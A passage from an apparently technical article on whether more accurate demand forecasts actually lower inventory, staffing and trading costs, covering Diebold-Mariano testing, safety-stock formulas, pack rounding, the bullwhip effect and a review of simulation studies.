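The p-value is 0.20 in every row. A planner who expected no difference should still switch if it is free, because even weak evidence raises the expected saving above zero, but should not pay €5,000 a year to do so. The planner in the last row, who expected the new system to do worse, should refuse even a free switch. That expectation would be reasonable if, for example, the company had tried several similar systems and most had done worse than its own buyers.

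A switching cost is therefore a good reason for caution, and Kunst's assumption that a better model costs almost nothing extra does not hold for a company that has to replace its software. But the DM test is a poor way to apply that caution, because it uses the same 5 percent threshold for a free change of settings as for a million-euro installation.

Mistakes can also have unequal costs. A bad forecast might cause stockouts that lose a major customer, while a good one only trims the stock. In a simplified case with two possible outcomes, switching gains G if the new system is better and loses L if it is worse, with the cost of switching included in both. Switching pays on average if the chance that the new system is better exceeds

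L/(G + L).

The chance has to exceed 50 percent if the loss and the gain are equal, and 75 percent if the loss is three times the gain. In the example, the planner with no opinion should switch unless a wrong switch loses more than nine times what a right one gains. For the planner who expected no difference, the limit is about three times.

The same formula gives the ratio of the loss from a wrong switch to the gain from a right one at which the usual significance rule would be right. For a planner with no prior opinion, a DM statistic of 1.96 in the new system's favour means a 97.5 percent chance that it is better. Requiring that much certainty makes sense if a wrong switch loses 39 times what a right one gains. Some decisions may be like that, such as replacing the forecasts behind a hospital's blood supply. For most warehouses the ratio is probably far lower, especially if the company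 can return to its old system after a few bad months.

A planner who is unsure can also extend the trial, and the same approach gives an upper limit on what the extension is worth. For the planner who expected no difference and faces a switching cost of €5,000 a year, the trial leaves about a 31 percent chance that the true saving exceeds the cost. Learning the exact saving would be worth about €840 on average for each year of use, or roughly €2,500 over three years. A longer trial would leave some uncertainty, so it would be worth less.

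## How forecast errors become operating costs

The savings in the last examples were already in euros, but a forecasting trial produces errors in units. To convert those errors into euros, a planner has to work out how the forecast affects orders under the ordering rule. Kolassa (2023), in *Using Simulation to Determine When Forecast Accuracy Matters*, argues that accuracy can only be valued in the context of the decision it supports, which for stock is how much to order and when.

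### From forecast to order

Many companies use an order-up-to policy. At each review, the planner adds up the stock on hand and on order, subtracts any unfilled customer orders, and orders enough to bring the total up to a target level. Today's order has to last until the next one arrives. If the planner orders every week and delivery takes three weeks, the target has to cover four weeks of demand. Petropoulos, Wang and Disney (2019), in *The inventory performance of forecasting methods*, call the total over this whole period lead-time demand. The target level is

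S = F + zσ,

where F is the forecast of lead-time demand and σ is the standard deviation of that forecast's errors. The term zσ is the safety stock. If the errors are normally distributed, z is Φ⁻¹(α), where α is the service level the company wants and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ. For a 95 percent service level, z is 1.645.

A more accurate forecast has a smaller σ, so the company needs less safety stock for the same service level. The cost depends on how much stock remains at the end of a period and how many units are short. For unbiased normal errors,

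expected shortage = σ[φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))]

expected stock on hand = zσ + expected shortage,

where φ is the standard normal density. If holding a unit for one period costs h and being a unit short for one period costs b, the expected cost per period is

C = h × expected stock on hand + b × expected shortage.

The cost is lowest when the service level equals b/(b + h). The formula then shortens to

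C = (b + h) × σ × φ(z),

so cost is proportional to the standard deviation of the forecast error. Petropoulos and colleagues caution that this requires normal errors with a known standard deviation, and that their own data met neither condition. The formula also assumes that customers wait for missing units instead of buying elsewhere.

### One item, and ten thousand

Suppose a product costs €1 per unit per day to hold and €19 per unit per day when it is short. The service level with the lowest expected cost is 19/(19 + 1), or 95 percent. A new forecasting system lowers the standard deviation of the error in lead-time demand from 10.00 to 9.95 units, which lowers the mean squared error from 100 to about 99.

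| | Current system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the error | 10.00 | 9.95 |
| Safety stock | 16.45 | 16.37 |
| Expected stock on hand | 16.66 | 16.57 |
| Expected shortage | 0.209 | 0.208 |
| Holding cost per day | €16.66 | €16.57 |
| Shortage cost per day | €3.97 | €3.95 |
| Total cost per day | €20.63 | €20.52 |

The new system saves about 10 cents a day on one product, or €38 a year, which is less than the cost of an afternoon of an analyst's time. But a company with 10,000 such products would save about €376,000 a year. Correlation between the products makes the total saving vary more from year to year without changing its average.

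The planner also has to estimate σ. With 48 independent forecast errors, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 1 unit, which puts the safety stock off by about 1.7 units. The two systems' safety stocks differ by only 0.08 units, so for a single product, the error in estimating σ typically affects the stock about twenty times as much as the choice of system does.

### Packs and minimum orders

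Suppliers often sell only in whole packs. Wen, Graves and Ren (2011), who worked with a large US retailer, describe cartons of 24 or 48 units and inner packs of 6 or 8. In the example, suppose both systems forecast a lead-time demand of 100 units, the supplier sells packs of 12, and the company has no stock. The target levels are 116.45 and 116.37, which both round up to 120. The planner orders ten packs with either system, so the company saves nothing on that order.

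The saving is not always zero. Suppose the company has 21 units and the new system forecasts 101 instead of 100. Under the current system's target, the company needs 95.45 more units, which rounds up to eight packs. Under the new system's target, it needs 96.37, which rounds up to nine packs, so it orders twelve more units even though the target is less than one unit higher.

In general, if two target levels are g units apart and g is less than 12, the orders differ when a multiple of 12 lies between the two amounts needed. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall anywhere between two multiples, the probability is g/12. The average change in the order is therefore

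(g/12) × 12 = g,

the same as without packs. Rounding replaces many tiny changes with a few large ones. An extra pack ordered this week also means that the planner will need less next week, so the difference partly corrects itself.

The two forecasts usually differ by more than the two safety stocks do. *Incorporating demand uncertainty and forecast error in supply chain planning models* (Fildes and Kingsman, 2011) separates the randomness in demand, which no forecaster can remove, from the extra error of a forecast that is not the best possible. If the current system's forecasts equal the new system's plus unrelated noise, that noise has a variance of about 1, the difference between the two mean squared errors. The forecasts are then 0.8 units apart on average, enough to change about one order in 15.

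Rounding up leaves the company with an average of 6 units more than the target, which raises the expected cost from €20.63 to €23.72 a day. With the new system the cost is €23.63, so the saving is still 9 cents a day. For 10,000 products, the saving is about €344,000 a year, 8 percent less than it would be without packs.

Arthur Veinott proved in *The Optimal Inventory Policy for Batch Ordering* (1965) that the best policy with fixed packs is to wait until stock falls below a certain level, then order the fewest packs that bring it back to at least that level. The best level is lower than the usual target because packs already bring extra stock. With the best level, the new system saves 9.8 cents a day if the packs contain 12 units and 7.4 cents if they contain 48. Belt explains in *When is forecast accuracy important in the retail industry?* (2017) that large packs reduce the value of accuracy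 because the store has plenty of stock for a long time after a large delivery, and a forecast error can cause a shortage only in the last few days before the next one. Doubling the pack size roughly halves the number of such days.

Minimum orders have a similar effect. If a product sells 25 units a week and the supplier requires at least 100 per order, the company orders about once a month. A slightly better forecast will sometimes move an order a week earlier or later, but it will rarely change the quantity.

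### Long review periods

With less frequent reviews, each target has to cover more periods, so the sum of the errors matters more than the error in each period. Suppose two systems have weekly errors with a standard deviation of 5 units, and the target has to cover four weeks. If the first system's errors are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of 10 units. If the second system's errors in any two weeks have a correlation of 0.5, the sum has a standard deviation of 15.8 units, because weeks of unexpectedly high demand tend to occur together. The safety stocks for a 95 percent service level are 16 and 26 units, respectively.

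A Diebold-Mariano test on the one-week-ahead errors would not detect the difference between these systems. To detect it, the planner has to add up the forecasts and outcomes over four weeks and test the errors in the totals, allowing for autocorrelation up to at least three lags because the totals overlap.

Bias, a tendency to forecast consistently too high or too low, accumulates faster than random error. Over sixteen weeks instead of four, the total effect of a constant bias quadruples, while the standard deviation of the summed random errors only doubles if the weekly errors are independent. In Belt's simulations with real sales data, longer delivery times made bias more harmful but did not significantly change the harm from random errors, which partly cancelled out. But most products in the study were delivered in one day, so the finding may not apply to a company that waits months for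 parts.

### Bias and unequal costs

Forecasts with the same mean squared error can have very different costs. The table compares three systems for the same product, each with a mean squared error of 125. Two have a standard deviation of 10 and biases of 5 units in opposite directions. The third has no bias but a standard deviation of 11.18. In each case, the planner sets the safety stock at 1.645 standard deviations and doesn't know about any bias.

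| Forecast of lead-time demand | Mean squared error | Service level | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units too low on average | 125 | 87% | €24.00 |
| No bias, more random error | 125 | 95% | €23.06 |
| 5 units too high on average | 125 | 98% | €22.59 |

The low forecasts cost the most because they use up part of the safety stock, and a missing unit costs nineteen times as much as an extra one. High forecasts cost the least here because they add stock, but they would cost the most if the product spoiled quickly and customers were willing to wait.

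Kourentzes, Trapero and Barrow (2019) argue in *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning* that reducing bias matters more for stock decisions than improving accuracy, because safety stock already allows for random errors but not for a persistent error in one direction. Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026) similarly found in *Accuracy Is Not Service* that the direction of bias explained a spare parts supplier's service level better than accuracy did. A steady bias is also easier to remove than random error. Once the planner knows that a system forecasts 5 units too low, adding 5 to each forecast reduces the cost to €20.63.

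Accuracy is worth more when the ratio of shortage cost to holding cost is higher, but the increase is less than proportional. If a missing unit costs the same as an extra one, the best target includes no safety stock and each unit of standard deviation costs €0.80 a day. At a ratio of 19 it costs €2.06, and at 99 it costs €2.67. Going from 19 to 99 makes shortages about five times as expensive but raises the value of accuracy by only 29 percent, because the company responds by holding more stock. The shortage cost is often a guess. Kourentzes and colleagues note that it is hard to obtain, which is why companies tend to choose a service level instead.

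### Planners' overrides

The forecast affects cost only if planners use it. Suppose a buyer worried by past stockouts always keeps 26.45 units above the forecast, 10 more than the formula recommends. The service level rises to 99.6 percent and the cost to €26.70 a day. Shortages are then rare with either forecasting system, so the new one saves about 1 cent a day instead of 10. The company would gain far more from persuading the buyer to lower the margin than from improving the forecast.

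Buyers can also make orders less stable. *On replenishment rules, forecasting and the bullwhip effect in supply chains* (Disney and Lambrecht, 2008) reports that people read too much into recent changes in demand, confuse forecasts with sales targets, and lose track of what they have already ordered. A buyer who forgets that 50 units are on their way will order them again. A trial that compares only the two systems' original forecasts will miss these effects, so it should also record the numbers buyers finally use.

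### Forecasts that jump

An unstable forecast can be expensive even if it is accurate. After last period's order, the stock on hand and on order equalled last period's target, and demand has since reduced it. The new order therefore has to replace that demand and make up any change in the target:

order = latest demand + (new target − previous target).

Petropoulos and colleagues show that, if the safety stock is constant, the variance of orders is the sum of the variance of demand, the variance of the changes in the lead-time forecast, and twice the covariance between those changes and demand.

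Suppose demand averages 100 units a month with a standard deviation of 20, and the stock target covers two months of demand. One system's monthly forecasts alternate between 105 and 95. A second system forecasts 105 every month for one year and 95 every month for the next. Both miss the true average by 5 units every month, so they have the same expected squared error. But the first system's target alternates between 210 and 190 units, plus safety stock, so its orders average 120 units one month and 80 the next. The variance of its orders is twice that of demand. The second system's target changes only once a year, so the variance of its orders is about 8 percent higher than that of demand.

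This tendency of orders to vary more than the demand behind them is called the bullwhip effect. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) describes how Procter & Gamble executives found that retail sales of Pampers nappies fluctuated only moderately, while distributors' orders varied surprisingly widely. The effect can grow at each stage of a supply chain. At a lighting manufacturer that Disney and Lambrecht studied, the standard deviation of weekly sales to small markets was 0.76 times the average. The ratio was 1.20 for shipments to the local warehouses and 2.21 for shipments from the central distribution centre to the distribution centre that supplied those warehouses.

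Ordinary forecasting methods contribute to this. Drezner, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2000) quantified the contribution of forecasting and lead times for a retailer supplied by one manufacturer. The simplest case is a forecast equal to average demand over the last p months, with a target that covers n months. If demand in different months is independent, the ratio of the variance of orders to the variance of demand is

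1 + 2n/p + 2(n/p)².

With n = 2, the ratio is 3.2 for a three-month average and 1.4 for a twelve-month average. If the target has to cover six months, the ratio is 2.5 even with the twelve-month average. The longer average is also more accurate here. If demand had a trend, though, the longer average would lag behind it, and a planner would have to weigh accuracy against stability.

Much of the cost of unstable orders falls on the supplier, who pays for overtime in one month and idle machines in the next. A retailer comparing forecasts by its own stock costs will overlook this cost unless the supplier passes it on. Order batching, price promotions and customers who inflate their orders during shortages also cause the bullwhip effect, so a steadier forecast removes only part of it.

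Planners can keep the same forecast and still reduce the swings by ordering only part of the difference between the target and current stock. In one of Disney and Lambrecht's examples, demand averages 500 units per period with a standard deviation of 100. Correcting a sixth of the difference each period cut the variance of orders by 91 percent, but the company needed about 126 more units of safety stock, a quarter of one period's average demand, to keep supplying 99.5 percent of demand from stock.

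The alternative is to train the forecasting model to change its forecasts less. *Accuracy-Preserving Stability Regularization for Large-Scale Retail Demand Forecasting* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty for differences between one day's forecast and the next. On Walmart sales, this made the forecasts about 7 percent steadier than a standard model's and raised the root mean squared error by at most 0.72 percent. The effect on a supplier is uncertain because the study did not simulate orders and measured changes from one forecast day to the next rather than revisions of the forecast for the same day.

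### Capacity in whole units

Staffing involves the same trade-off as stock, except that unused hours do not carry over to the next day. Suppose each worker at a parcel depot sorts 400 parcels per shift for €160, or €0.40 per parcel, and overtime costs €0.60 per parcel. Each parcel's worth of unused capacity wastes €0.40, while each parcel sorted on overtime costs €0.20 more than it would have during a regular shift. The cheapest schedule therefore avoids overtime on one day in three, because 0.20/(0.20 + 0.40) is a third. If forecast errors have a standard deviation of 600 parcels, the manager should plan for 258 parcels fewer than the forecast.

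Suppose one system forecasts 9,000 parcels for tomorrow and another forecasts 9,100. After the adjustment, the forecasts translate to 21.9 and 22.1 workers, so the manager schedules 22 in both cases. Any forecast between about 8,860 and 9,260 would lead to the same schedule. If volumes vary widely from day to day, a 100-parcel difference between forecasts will change the schedule by one worker on about one day in four.

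If volumes are stable, however, the effect may not average out as it does with packs. Leftover stock shifts the starting point of each new order, so small differences in the forecast eventually change an order, but the depot carries nothing over from one day to the next. If both systems' forecasts always stay between 8,860 and 9,260, the manager will schedule 22 workers every day, and the more accurate system will never save anything.

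Spare capacity can keep forecast errors from adding to costs, even when volumes vary. If the depot has 25 permanent workers whom it pays whether or not there is work, it can sort 10,000 parcels a day at no extra cost. The forecast then matters only on days when volume might exceed 10,000, or if the manager can use it to send some workers to other tasks.

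## What studies of accuracy and operating results have found

A company can base its real orders on only one forecast at a time, so it never learns what another forecast would have cost in the same months. Researchers therefore use simulation. They forecast a past record of demand with several methods, apply the same ordering rule to each set of forecasts, and add up the resulting stock, shortages and costs. They disagree about how closely accuracy and cost are related, partly because they assume different ordering rules and costs.

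### Similar accuracy, different stock results

Petropoulos and colleagues compared nine forecasting methods and two combinations of methods on 334 monthly industry series from the M3 competition, each 8 to 12 years long. They began with the first 36 months of each series, forecast the next twelve and set an order with an order-up-to policy. They then added a month and repeated the process until the record ended. They tried lead times of up to twelve months and target service levels of 90, 95 and 99 percent.

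One of their accuracy measures was the mean absolute scaled error, which divides a method's average miss by the average change from the same month a year earlier. For the stock results, they combined holding cost (H), the variance of orders (V) and the service level (α) into one number:

√{[(H/H̄)² + (V/V̄)² + (ᾱ/α)²]/3},

where a bar marks the average over all eleven methods. A lower value is better. The table gives both measures for seven of the methods, with ranks out of eleven in brackets.

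| Method | Scaled error | Combined inventory measure |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ETS and automatic ARIMA | 0.827 (1) | 0.962 (3) |
| MAPA | 0.832 (2) | 0.930 (1) |
| ETS | 0.851 (3) | 0.991 (7) |
| Theta | 0.862 (4) | 0.952 (2) |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 0.865 (5) | 0.976 (4) |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.880 (6) | 1.004 (8) |
| Naive | 0.945 (9) | 1.819 (11) |

Exponential smoothing forecasts from an average that gives recent months more weight, and ETS automatically picks a version of it for each series. MAPA forecasts monthly, two-monthly and longer totals, up to a year, then combines these forecasts.

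The rank-based test showed no significant differences in accuracy among the first five methods in the table, but MAPA was significantly better than every other method on the inventory measure. A planner who looked only at the accuracy test could have concluded that the choice among the five did not matter.

MAPA's advantage came from steadier forecasts and from errors that cancelled more over the lead time, neither of which the scaled error measures. With a twelve-month lead time, the variance of the changes in MAPA's lead-time forecast was 11 times the variance of monthly demand, compared with 22 times for the next steadiest method and 29 times for ETS. ETS's scaled error was only 2 percent larger than MAPA's, but the variance of its errors in twelve-month totals was 35 percent larger.

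The size of the advantage depends on who pays for unstable orders. When Petropoulos and colleagues left out the variance of orders and compared holding cost with service level, MAPA was average at a twelve-month lead time. Their inventory measure gave its three parts equal weight, but the rankings barely changed when they varied the weights between 0.2 and 0.5.

ETS's fall from third on accuracy to seventh on inventory is less certain, because the test found no significant difference among the methods ranked second to eighth on inventory. Across all eleven methods, the two rankings agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The three least accurate methods also had the three worst inventory results, so accuracy was useful for ruling out bad methods, although it was a poor guide for choosing among the good ones.

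The series describe whole industries, and demand for single products is usually more erratic. The methods also fell short of their target service levels, partly because their forecast errors were not normally distributed.

### Where accuracy and cost improved together

Wang and Petropoulos (2016), in *To select or to combine?*, came closest to formally testing both accuracy and cost. They had 1,101 series from a pharmaceutical company, each with 25 periods of demand, a forecast from statistical software, and an expert's revision of that forecast. They kept 578 series with stable demand, used the first ten periods to compare the two forecasts' past performance, and simulated orders over the last fifteen. They then compared several ways of choosing a forecast, using paired t-tests across the products.

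The software's forecasts and the experts' revisions did not differ significantly in accuracy or cost. A simple average of the two had the lowest absolute error and the lowest total cost, and most of the improvements from averaging or selecting forecasts were significant. Selecting the forecast that had been more accurate so far for each product improved accuracy by up to 5.3 percent and cut total cost by up to 3.7 percent. It also reduced the variance of orders and stock by an average of 16 percent. None of the strategies differed significantly in service level.

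Choosing the forecast that had varied less worked even better, cutting the variance of orders by up to 27 percent and giving more accurate forecasts than choosing by past accuracy. Wang and Petropoulos suggest this is because the rule could use the forecast for the coming period, whereas the accuracy rule could use a forecast only once its outcome was known. Noise may also have contributed, since ten to twenty-four past errors are a weak basis for deciding which of two similar forecasts is better.

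They rescaled every product's demand to have the same variance, so a cheap product counted as much as an expensive one. A company's monetary saving could therefore be larger or smaller than 3.7 percent. They also excluded products with unstable demand, for which the choice of forecast may matter most.

Expert revisions seem to have helped more in an earlier study, *Judging the judges through accuracy-implication metrics* (Syntetos, Nikolopoulos and Boylan, 2010). According to Petropoulos and colleagues, it showed that small accuracy gains from such revisions could greatly reduce stock of fast-selling products. The safety stock formula alone cannot explain this, because reducing the standard deviation by 2 percent lowers the safety stock by only 2 percent. The rest of the reduction must have another source, such as less bias or errors that cancel over the lead time.

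An earlier study, *Evaluating Forecast Performance in an Inventory Control System* (Gardner, 1990), plotted investment in stock against customer service for a large military distribution system. The choice of forecasting method made an important difference to the investment needed for any given level of service. Damped exponential smoothing, which assumes that trends gradually flatten out, gave the best results. In the M3 simulation, damped smoothing ranked only sixth of eleven on the inventory measure, so a good result in one supply system may not carry over to another.

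### Less accurate forecasts with better results

Kourentzes and colleagues deliberately gave up some forecast accuracy. They used 173 weeks of sales for 229 products from a British maker of cleaning and hygiene products, and tested their forecasts on the last 52 weeks. All the forecasts came from simple exponential smoothing, whose main setting is the weight it gives to the latest sales. The usual way to choose that weight is to minimise past squared errors. The researchers also simulated the company's stock with many possible weights and chose the one that brought the past service level closest to its target.

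The table compares the forecasts from the stock simulation with those that minimised one-week-ahead squared errors.

| Lead time | Target service level | Error in weekly forecasts | Error in lead-time totals | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 90% | 3% larger | 9% larger | 32% smaller |
| 3 weeks | 99% | 6% larger | 16% larger | 62% smaller |
| 5 weeks | 90% | 1% larger | 3% larger | 26% smaller |
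| 5 weeks | 99% | 2% larger | 9% larger | 53% smaller |

The less accurate forecasts came closer to the target service levels and left fewer units short for a given amount of stock. A Diebold-Mariano test on squared errors could therefore have favoured the forecasts that served the company worse. Kourentzes and colleagues did not formally test any of these differences, and they studied one company's products with no strong trends or seasonal patterns.

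*Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues, 2026) also found a mismatch between accuracy and cost, using a simulation of truck parts. The researchers could not publish their industrial partner's data, so they generated artificial demand from models of how parts fail. They created 48 scenarios, each with three years of daily demand at four dealers. They trained seven forecasting methods on the first two years and used them to forecast the third. Finally, they calculated the cost of stock, orders, transport, rush deliveries and poor service.

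| Method | Mean absolute error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Croston's method | 0.52 | 740,000 |
| Random forest | 0.43 | 750,000 |
| ARIMA | 0.53 | 750,000 |
| XGBoost | 0.43 | 820,000 |
| Support vector regression | 0.50 | 840,000 |

Croston's method, which dates from 1972, separately forecasts how often customers want a part and how many they want each time. It had the lowest cost, although its absolute error was 21 percent larger than that of XGBoost, a machine learning method. Random forest, another machine learning method, was as accurate as XGBoost, and its cost was only about 1 percent higher than that of Croston's method. Greater accuracy therefore did not in itself raise costs, but comparing accuracy could not reveal the 9 percent difference in cost between random forest and XGBoost.

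Within each scenario, the correlation between absolute error and cost averaged −0.16, so larger errors went with slightly lower costs. But each correlation comes from only seven methods, and Fukuhara and colleagues did not test whether the cost differences could be due to chance. The ordering rule also assumed normal demand, which is unrealistic for parts that sell on few days.

Each method was tuned to minimise absolute error, which may have contributed because it rewards forecasts near the median. If a dealer sells a part on fewer than half of all days, the median is zero, and a forecast of zero gives the dealer no reason to stock the part.

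### Better forecasts that change nothing

Many improvements in accuracy may have no effect on orders. Robette (2023), in *Does Improved Forecast Accuracy Translate to Business Value?*, tested this using about 130 sets of forecasts for Walmart products that the M5 forecasting competition's organisers had published. He simulated weekly orders with a three-day lead time and compared the financial results of more and less accurate forecasts in over 9 million cases.

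| Effect of the more accurate forecast | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| No change in the financial result | 80% |
| Better result | 12.6% |
| Worse result | 7.3% |

When the more accurate forecast changed the result, it made the result worse more than a third of the time. The net financial effect was still clearly positive, because the losses offset only about 28 percent of the gains. These shares were similar for other measures of accuracy.

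Robette, a practitioner, had to assume much of what determines these results. Walmart's data do not include its ordering rules, pack sizes or profit margins, so he took plausible values from other sources. He warns that a different cost structure or different constraints could produce radically different results.

The 80 percent also depends on the length of the simulation, and far fewer improvements would have had no effect over a longer period. The competition's forecasts covered 28 days, enough for only about four weekly orders per product. In the earlier example with packs of 12, two slightly different forecasts led to different orders about one time in 15. If the orders were independent, the two forecasts would have a 76 percent chance of producing the same four orders, but only a 3 percent chance of producing the same 52 orders over a year.

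The share also depends on which forecasts were entered in the competition. Many of the published sets came from its best entrants, and if their forecasts for a product were nearly identical, switching to the more accurate one would rarely change an order. More orders should change when a company replaces a poor system with a good one.

Robette has since worked on finding the products for which a better forecast would pay. *Forecast Desirability* (Robette, 2024) recommends ceiling analysis, which in general means replacing one part of a system with a perfect version to find the most that improving that part could gain. If a perfect forecast would save only €50 a year on a product, the company can leave that product's forecast alone. A high ceiling is less informative, because some randomness in demand cannot be forecast.

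Robette and Warembourg (2025) continued this work with new experiments in *When Better Forecasts Don't Help*. They propose sorting products by how likely a better forecast is to add value, so that analysts can focus on the most promising ones.

### Why the findings differ

The cost of a shortage relative to the cost of holding stock explains part of the disagreement. Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, simulated holding, ordering and lost-sales costs with the M5 data. They found that accuracy mattered more when holding costs were similar to or larger than the cost of lost sales. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method was not always the best, especially when lead times were short, reviews were frequent and demand was intermittent (with many periods of no sales).

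This seems to contradict the stock formula, in which accuracy becomes more valuable as shortages become more expensive. But that formula assumes normally distributed forecast errors. With real sales, a company that wants to avoid expensive shortages has to stock for unusually high demand. A method with a small average error can still estimate those high levels badly.

Another simulation with M5 data shows how the cost of a shortage can change which forecast leads to the lowest cost. Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, forecast 28 days of food sales in California with seven methods. Each day they ordered the forecast amount, and charged 1 for each unit left over and 2, 5 or 10 for each unit short. Readers can use the published costs to calculate the average surplus and shortage per product per day. These two averages add up to the mean absolute error.

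| Method | Absolute error | Surplus | Shortage | Cost if a shortage costs 2 | If it costs 5 | If it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.243 | 0.627 | 0.615 | 1.858 | 3.704 | 6.781 |
| Temporal CNN | 1.293 | 0.697 | 0.595 | 1.888 | 3.674 | 6.652 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.293 | 0.652 | 0.640 | 1.933 | 3.854 | 7.054 |
| Naive | 1.505 | 0.751 | 0.754 | 2.259 | 4.521 | 8.291 |

Of two neural networks, the LSTM was more accurate, but the temporal CNN's forecasts were slightly higher on average, so they led to shortages less often. The two cost the same when a shortage costs 3.5 times as much as a surplus. The LSTM is cheaper below that ratio and more expensive above it. Gradient boosting had the same absolute error as the temporal CNN but cost more at every ratio because more of its errors were shortages.

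Much of this comes from the ordering rule. If a shortage costs ten times as much as a surplus, a store should order enough to cover demand on about 91 percent of days. Marik and colleagues added no safety stock, so forecasts that are too high have an advantage in their simulation. Even with the temporal CNN, the stores could supply only 63 percent of demand. With suitable safety stock, the LSTM might have been cheapest throughout. The two networks' costs also differ by at most 2 percent, and the test covers only 28 days. Although the study describes a system with a warehouse and stores, its published figures cover only one level of stock.

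In *Better Forecasts or More Appropriate Stock Control Policies?*, Theodorou and Spiliotis (2023) found that more accurate forecasts generally lowered stock costs in the M5 data, but that optimising the stock policy brought greater benefits. A study that fixes a poor stock policy in advance may therefore give a misleading estimate of what better accuracy is worth to a company that could also improve its policy.

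How well accuracy predicts operating results also depends on the demand pattern. The monthly industry series in the M3 simulation are mostly smooth, and the least accurate methods also had the worst stock results. The truck parts sold only occasionally, so forecasts close to zero could score well on accuracy, and accuracy was almost useless for predicting cost.

Researchers also reach different conclusions depending on whether they count cases or money. Robette found that a better forecast helped in only one case in eight, but accuracy came out ahead in the total money. Similarly, in the M3 simulation, MAPA had the best average rank on the inventory measure for 122 seasonal series without a trend, but only the eighth-best average value. It usually did well, but its few bad results were severe enough to worsen its average. A company that pays for those bad results should count them at their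 full size.

### Results from companies and energy markets

Companies sometimes report savings from forecasts that they actually used. Foresight (2025), a magazine for forecasting practitioners, summarised the projects of the five finalists for an award for the impact of forecasting in practice. Three of them involved both accuracy and an operating result:

- Wayfair, an online furniture retailer and the winner, reduced the error and bias of its monthly forecasts for millions of products and made them more stable. It put the financial effect in the tens of millions of dollars.
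- Ipiranga, a Brazilian fuel distributor, reduced its forecast error and improved its operating cash flow.
- Open Grid Europe, a gas network operator, reduced the error of its hourly forecasts of gas flows while keeping supplies reliable.

These results come from real operations rather than simulations. But the award was for impact, so the finalists are not typical of forecasting projects. Wayfair improved accuracy, bias and stability together, so it is hard to say how much of the financial benefit came from accuracy. A company that only compares its finances before and after adopting a new system may also credit the forecasts with gains that came from a good year. Maersk, another finalist, uses simulations to estimate the monetary value of its forecasts for moving empty containers.

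A more accurate forecast of electricity prices may not increase profit either. Researchers often compare these forecasts with the Diebold-Mariano test, but a trader's profit may depend on the order of the prices rather than their level. For example, a battery owner who can buy electricity at 3 a.m. or 1 p.m. and sell it at 7 p.m. can pick the cheaper buying hour if the forecast ranks those two hours correctly, even if it gets both prices wrong.

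| | 3 a.m. | 1 p.m. | 7 p.m. | Mean absolute error | Profit per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual price | €30 | €20 | €90 | | |
| Forecast A | €45 | €35 | €105 | €15 | €70 |
| Forecast B | €24 | €26 | €90 | €4 | €60 |

Forecast A is far too high in every hour, but it correctly shows 1 p.m. as the cheaper time to buy. Forecast B is much more accurate but gets this wrong. If the same pattern recurred with small variations, a Diebold-Mariano test on absolute errors would strongly favour forecast B, even though using it would earn less.

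A better forecast of electricity demand saves a power company money only if it changes which generators run or how much they produce. Correcting the forecast by 20 megawatts can avoid an expensive generator start-up on one day and make almost no difference on another.

### How rarely the two kinds of result appear together

Very few studies report both Diebold-Mariano test results and operational results, so there is no good estimate of how often a significant difference in accuracy leads to lower costs, or how often an insignificant difference still comes with useful savings.

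Retail researchers use the test. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) applies the HLN correction to forecasts from large and small sets of candidate models. A reduced set of exponential smoothing models was never significantly less accurate than the other sets and was significantly more accurate in 50 to 100 percent of the comparisons. These tests compared the accuracy of the forecasts and their uncertainty ranges, not the stock or costs that would result.

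The studies by Petropoulos and colleagues and by Wang and Petropoulos tested both accuracy and stock results, but they compared methods across products instead of over time. Their tests therefore treat the products as independent, even when the same shocks affect many of them. With 578 products, a correlation of 0.01 between the products' results would make the correct standard error about 2.6 times as large. Some of the savings at the pharmaceutical company might no longer be statistically significant after that correction.

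Other researchers test only the operating results. *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and heavy-tailed forecast errors* (2026) compares two ways of setting safety stock for each product. The new method clearly reduced stock. Stockout severity differed by 0.131 standard deviations between the methods, with a p-value of 0.108, and the paper concludes that there is no evidence of a systematic worsening. If these figures come from a paired t-test, they imply about 150 products. A test with that many products has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a smaller one. Whether a smaller difference would matter depends on what the stockouts cost.

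## Testing costs instead of errors, and setting a difference that matters

An analyst can adapt the DM test in two ways to judge whether a difference is large enough to matter. One is to test against the smallest reduction in loss that would cover the cost of switching forecasts, instead of against zero. The other is to test the difference in operating cost instead of forecast errors.

### An interval for the average difference

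A confidence interval for the average loss differential uses the same numbers as the DM test:

d̄ ± c × SE, where SE = ω̂/√T.

For a 95 percent interval, the critical value c is 1.96 when the record is long. When the record is short, the analyst uses a larger value from Student's t distribution or the fixed-smoothing formula.

In the earlier comparison of two hourly forecasts, the mean squared errors were 100 and 99, and the differential had a long-run standard deviation of 50. After five years, or 43,800 hours, the standard error is 50/√43,800, or 0.239, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in mean squared error runs from 0.53 to 1.47. The DM statistic of 4.2 shows only that the second forecast is better, while the interval also shows that a reduction as large as 2 fits the data poorly.

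Intervals are just as useful when the test does not reject. In the twelve-month trial of the bulk material, the new system's average advantage was 1.2 tonnes, with an HLN-corrected interval from −0.2 to 2.6 tonnes. "No significant difference" would be a poor summary of that result, because the data fit an advantage of 2.4 tonnes as well as they fit no advantage.

### Moving the null hypothesis

Let θ be the smallest difference that matters. To check whether the new forecast's advantage exceeds it, the analyst computes

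DM(θ) = (d̄ − θ)/SE

and rejects the null hypothesis of an advantage of θ or less when the result is above 1.645. Subtracting a constant from every differential leaves the autocovariances unchanged, so the standard error stays the same. In the regression form of the test that Diebold describes, the analyst subtracts θ from each differential and tests the constant as before.

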